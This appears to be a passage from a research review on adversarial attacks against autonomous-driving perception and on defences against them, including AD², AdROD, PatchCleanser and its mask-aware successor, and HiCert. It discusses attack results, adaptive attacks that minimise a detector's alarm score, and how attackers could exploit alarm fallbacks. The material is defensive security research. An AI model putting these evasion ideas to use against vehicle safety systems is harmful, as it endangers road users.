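*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on two driving networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed loop and then built a detector for altered frames. Both networks combine several cameras with lidar. The attacks changed only the camera images, and the attacker could neither query the networks nor see their parameters.

The first attack blurs the image, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The second changes each pixel value by at most 4 or 8 levels so that detectors report ghost objects. The third adds coloured stripes like those caused by electromagnetic interference. Each attack altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame of a 1,130-metre drive at 20 frames a second. Without an attack, Transfuser had a driving score of 100 and Interfuser 74.2. The table gives the scores under attack.

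| Attack | Transfuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, limit 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, limit 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Stripes, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100 | 60.0 |
| Stripes, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
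| Stripes, high | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

The paper's headline result is a fall of up to 99 percent. Continuous blur does great damage. Under it, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights, while Interfuser covered only 9 percent of the route and was on average 5.1 metres from the lane centre. But blur isn't a learned attack, and it's easy to see. Transfuser's score of 0.3 under strong stripes is also less alarming than it looks, because the car committed no infraction but got stuck after about three metres of the route.

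The other scores are hard to interpret because each seems to come from a single run. Interfuser ran out of time when it was not attacked, yet completed the route perfectly in three of the attacked runs. With ghost objects at the lower limit, altering every fourth frame hurt Transfuser's performance more than altering every frame. Sahu and colleagues conclude that attacks about twice a second can destabilise driving. Transfuser did collide at least once in all six runs with an attack on every eleventh frame, but only repeated runs without an attack could show how often it crashes anyway.

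The lidar worked normally throughout but did not prevent these failures. A network that has learned to combine two sensors won't necessarily stop relying on one when they disagree. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which applies explicit rules to the network's output, though single runs can't confirm that explanation.

The detector takes two successive frames from each of three cameras with overlapping views. A small convolutional network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One transformer block then compares the images across the three cameras, another compares them across the two moments, and a final layer labels the current frames as normal or as one of the three attacks. The detector classified all 4,450 test examples correctly, compared with 98.1 percent for CyberDet, an earlier detector. It took 0.16 milliseconds per example on a workstation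 graphics card, a negligible delay at 20 frames a second.

Perfect accuracy on this test does not rule out frequent false alarms on the road. The test included 1,780 unaltered examples, and zero errors on them is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 0.17 percent, or roughly 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second. The test examples also came from a single simulated route.

The detector was trained on the same three attacks, so the test doesn't show whether it would detect a fourth. In a separate analysis that used no examples of the attacks, blurred frames were partly distinguishable from normal ones, but frames with ghost objects or stripes were not. The team didn't connect the detector to the driving networks, so the experiments don't show whether an alarm would have prevented any of the crashes.

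### Attackers who know about the defence

Sahu and colleagues also acknowledge that their attackers did not know about the detector. An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. If $A(x)$ is a detector's alarm score for frame $x$, an adaptive attacker can minimise

$$\ell(x+\delta)+\lambda A(x+\delta)$$

instead of the attack loss $\ell$ alone. A defence that has faced only attackers who ignore it may fail as soon as one takes it into account, so its protection remains unproven until someone has made a serious attempt to do so.

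Sahu and colleagues argue that an attacker would have difficulty adapting to their detector because doing so would require very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns. That is reasonable for blur and stripes but not for the ghost objects, which are a digital perturbation. An attacker whose malware controls every pixel value could train the attack against a copy of the detector. Even without the detector's gradients, an attack policy like the one Yoon's team trained could learn to avoid alarms if every alarm reduced its reward.

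Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on the defences in their benchmark. SAC, which finds and removes patches, was easy to bypass. PAD resisted the attacks well, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of computing gradients through its large segmentation model. This is weak evidence that PAD is robust, because an attacker may find a way around the missing gradients, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in a 2018 paper on defences that give "a false sense of security". PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a vehicle.

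A defence can fail against an adapted patch and still be useful. LGS, one of the defences Wu and colleagues tested, smooths areas of sharp contrast, where patches often are. It did not help against a deliberately smooth patch, which succeeded 41.4 percent of the time with LGS and 37.5 percent without it. But giving up contrast weakened the patch more than LGS did, so the attacker would have done better with the ordinary patch, which still succeeded 52.1 percent of the time against LGS.

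### A detector that changes with every frame

Wu and colleagues' own defence, AdROD, is designed to deny the attacker a fixed target. A small network turns random noise into adjustments to a detector's weights, producing up to ten different detectors for each frame. The same noise determines how the pixels are shuffled within small blocks, and each detector learns to find objects in images shuffled in its own way. A patch trained against one detector should fail against many of the others. AdROD trains only on ordinary images.

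In digital tests, AdROD cut the success rate of the strong stop-sign patch from 72.8 to 19.5 percent, about the same rate as with adversarial training. Unlike adversarial training, AdROD also worked well for other objects, cutting the success rate of square patches on pedestrians to 8.8 percent. It was less effective on recordings from an outside team's vehicle, where two patches succeeded 72 and 76 percent of the time without a defence and 22 to 35 percent of the time with AdROD.

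The team also tested adaptive attackers who knew the whole design except the random numbers. The best of these raised the success rate from the uninformed attacker's 19.5 percent to 25.7 percent. An attacker who trained against ten generated detectors achieved only 15.3 to 18.4 percent, but could have achieved 19.5 percent by reusing the uninformed attacker's patch, so the search must have failed to find the best patch. The 25.7 percent result is therefore only a lower bound on the success rate of the best possible adaptive attack.

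Running all ten detectors on every frame reduced the speed on an embedded computer from 67 to 5 frames a second. A second version, AdROD-II, normally runs only the original detector and a tracker. If a tracked object suddenly disappears and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II starts generating detectors and looks for it again. A Kalman filter's predictions trigger this search, though the filter is not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

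Wu and colleagues tested both versions in closed loop in CARLA, with a patched stop sign and speeds from 20 to 40 km/h. Without a defence, the car missed more stops as its speed rose. With the always-on version it missed none, even at 40 km/h with the detector running only 5 to 10 times a second. With AdROD-II it missed none up to 35 km/h but occasionally missed one at 40 km/h, because the defence had too few frames in which to detect the sign's disappearance. It missed more at 40 km/h when the detector ran at the slower rates.

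These are the best closed-loop results for any defence in this section, but the tests used a patch that was not adapted to AdROD. AdROD-II is also known to fail when a patch hides the sign from the moment it comes into view, because the defence triggers only when the tracker loses a sign it was already following. Neither version addresses false objects.

### Proving a limit on what a patch can do

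A certified defence comes with a proof that, on certain images, no attack within stated limits can change its answer, however much the attacker knows. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides this for image classifiers by covering parts of the image. Its proof assumes that the attacker adds one square patch, with any content and in any position, no larger than a size the defender has assumed.

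The defence needs a set of masks such that every possible patch fits completely inside at least one. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and the masks start every $s$ pixels, they must be at least

$$p+s-1$$

pixels wide. With $p=5$ and $s=5$ that is 9. A patch covering pixels 9 to 13, for example, just fits inside the mask covering pixels 5 to 13. The defence then works as follows:

1. It applies each mask separately and classifies each result. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
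2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every other mask in turn. If the answer never changes, it returns that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

To certify a clean image, the defender checks that the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker then adds a patch to that image. One mask, $m^*$, hides the patch completely and leaves the same pixels as the clean image under $m^*$, so the classifier gives the correct label with or without a second mask. The masked answers therefore can't all agree on a wrong label. A wrong minority answer can't pass the second step either, because adding $m^*$ hides the patch and restores the correct label.

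On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, the defence certified 62.1 percent of test images against a patch covering 2 percent of the image. It does much worse on traffic signs, because a mask large enough to cover a patch can also cover the part that gives the sign its meaning. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) used 36 masks, each nearly a third as wide as the image. One of its networks had an error rate of about 3 percent with a mask near the edge, but 50 to 59 percent with a mask over the centre. Signs for speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same when the digits are covered. Certification requires the correct label under all 666 single masks and pairs of masks, so errors under a few central masks are enough to prevent it. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test could be certified.

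Their remedy is to train the classifier on images covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre. The defence and its proof stay the same. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 test images that each version certified or classified correctly.

| Network and training | Certified | Correct with defence, clean | Correct with defence, patched | Correct without defence, patched |
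|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 1.7 | 93.8 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Small network, mask-aware | 53.5 | 93.2 | 80.9 | 70.0 |
| ResNet-50, normal | 4.8 | 96.1 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 60.0 | 93.7 | 85.7 | 80.7 |

Certified accuracy rose from 1.7–4.8 percent to 53.5–60.0 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell slightly. With normal training, the defence made the networks slightly worse against real patches. The attack in the patched tests targeted the undefended network, so it wasn't adaptive, but the certificate limits how much further an adaptive attacker could lower accuracy. For the defended ResNet-50, accuracy under the strongest permitted attack must be between 60.0 and 85.7 percent.

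It isn't clear how the retrained networks recognise a sign whose centre is covered. They may use the visible parts of the digits, but they may also have learned accidental cues from the background. The proof holds either way, but accidental cues could be missing on another road.

The certificate covers one square patch of at most 2.4 percent of the image. If the cropped image shows a scene 80 centimetres across, the patch can be a sticker about 12 centimetres wide. A larger sticker or a second one is not covered. The percentages are also measured on a labelled test set, so they can't be used to determine whether the image a car is processing is safe. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking methods can't issue a certificate for an image whose label a patch has already changed. Its method applies up to four masks, can certify such images, and reaches 35.1 percent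 certified accuracy on patched ImageNet images.

The traffic-sign certificate's most important limit is that it covers only classification. It assumes that another part of the system has already found the sign, so it doesn't protect against a patch that hides the sign from the detector, and it doesn't guarantee that the car will brake. Certified defences for detectors exist, but ObjectSeeker, the one Wu and colleagues tested, took 97 times as long as the detector alone. The three main stop-sign patches still succeeded against it 60 to 76 percent of the time, because it works poorly when the patch overlaps the object.

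### After an alarm

Some defences only raise an alarm and leave the response to the vehicle. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which guarantees a warning for every harmful patched version of a certified image. The system can then use a fallback strategy for images with warnings and treat the others as usual. Sahu and colleagues suggest a backup controller that parks the car safely, but leave it for future work.

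An attacker can exploit the fallback itself. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can trigger constant alarms in a defence of this kind, leaving a driverless car with neither a prediction nor a human to take over. If the car stops at every alarm, anyone with a suitable patch could stop it. Authentication has a similar weakness, since an attacker who corrupts every frame after it is signed can deprive the network of images, even though they can't fool it.

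Waiting for several alarms in a row before responding would filter out most isolated false alarms, but it would also miss an attack on every eleventh frame. The vehicle would also travel further before responding. At 40 km/h, it covers 1.7 metres in three frames at 20 frames a second, and 6.7 metres at five frames a second.

The right response also depends on the vehicle. A drone following a person can usually hover, which would end an attack like FlyTrap with little risk, but a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash. AdROD-II first responds to a suspected attack by running more detectors, and in the driving tests this often meant the car still stopped when it should. If the extra detectors don't find the object either, AdROD-II issues a warning and switches them off to save computation. The warning may mean that the attack has succeeded or that the object was never there,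 and the paper doesn't specify how the car should respond.

Slowing down would be a sensible next step in those tests. Reducing speed from 40 to 30 km/h shortens the braking distance from about 10 to 6 metres at a deceleration of 6 m/s², and the defended car missed no stops at 30 km/h. An attacker could still trigger alarms to slow the car, but that would do less harm than a missed stop sign.
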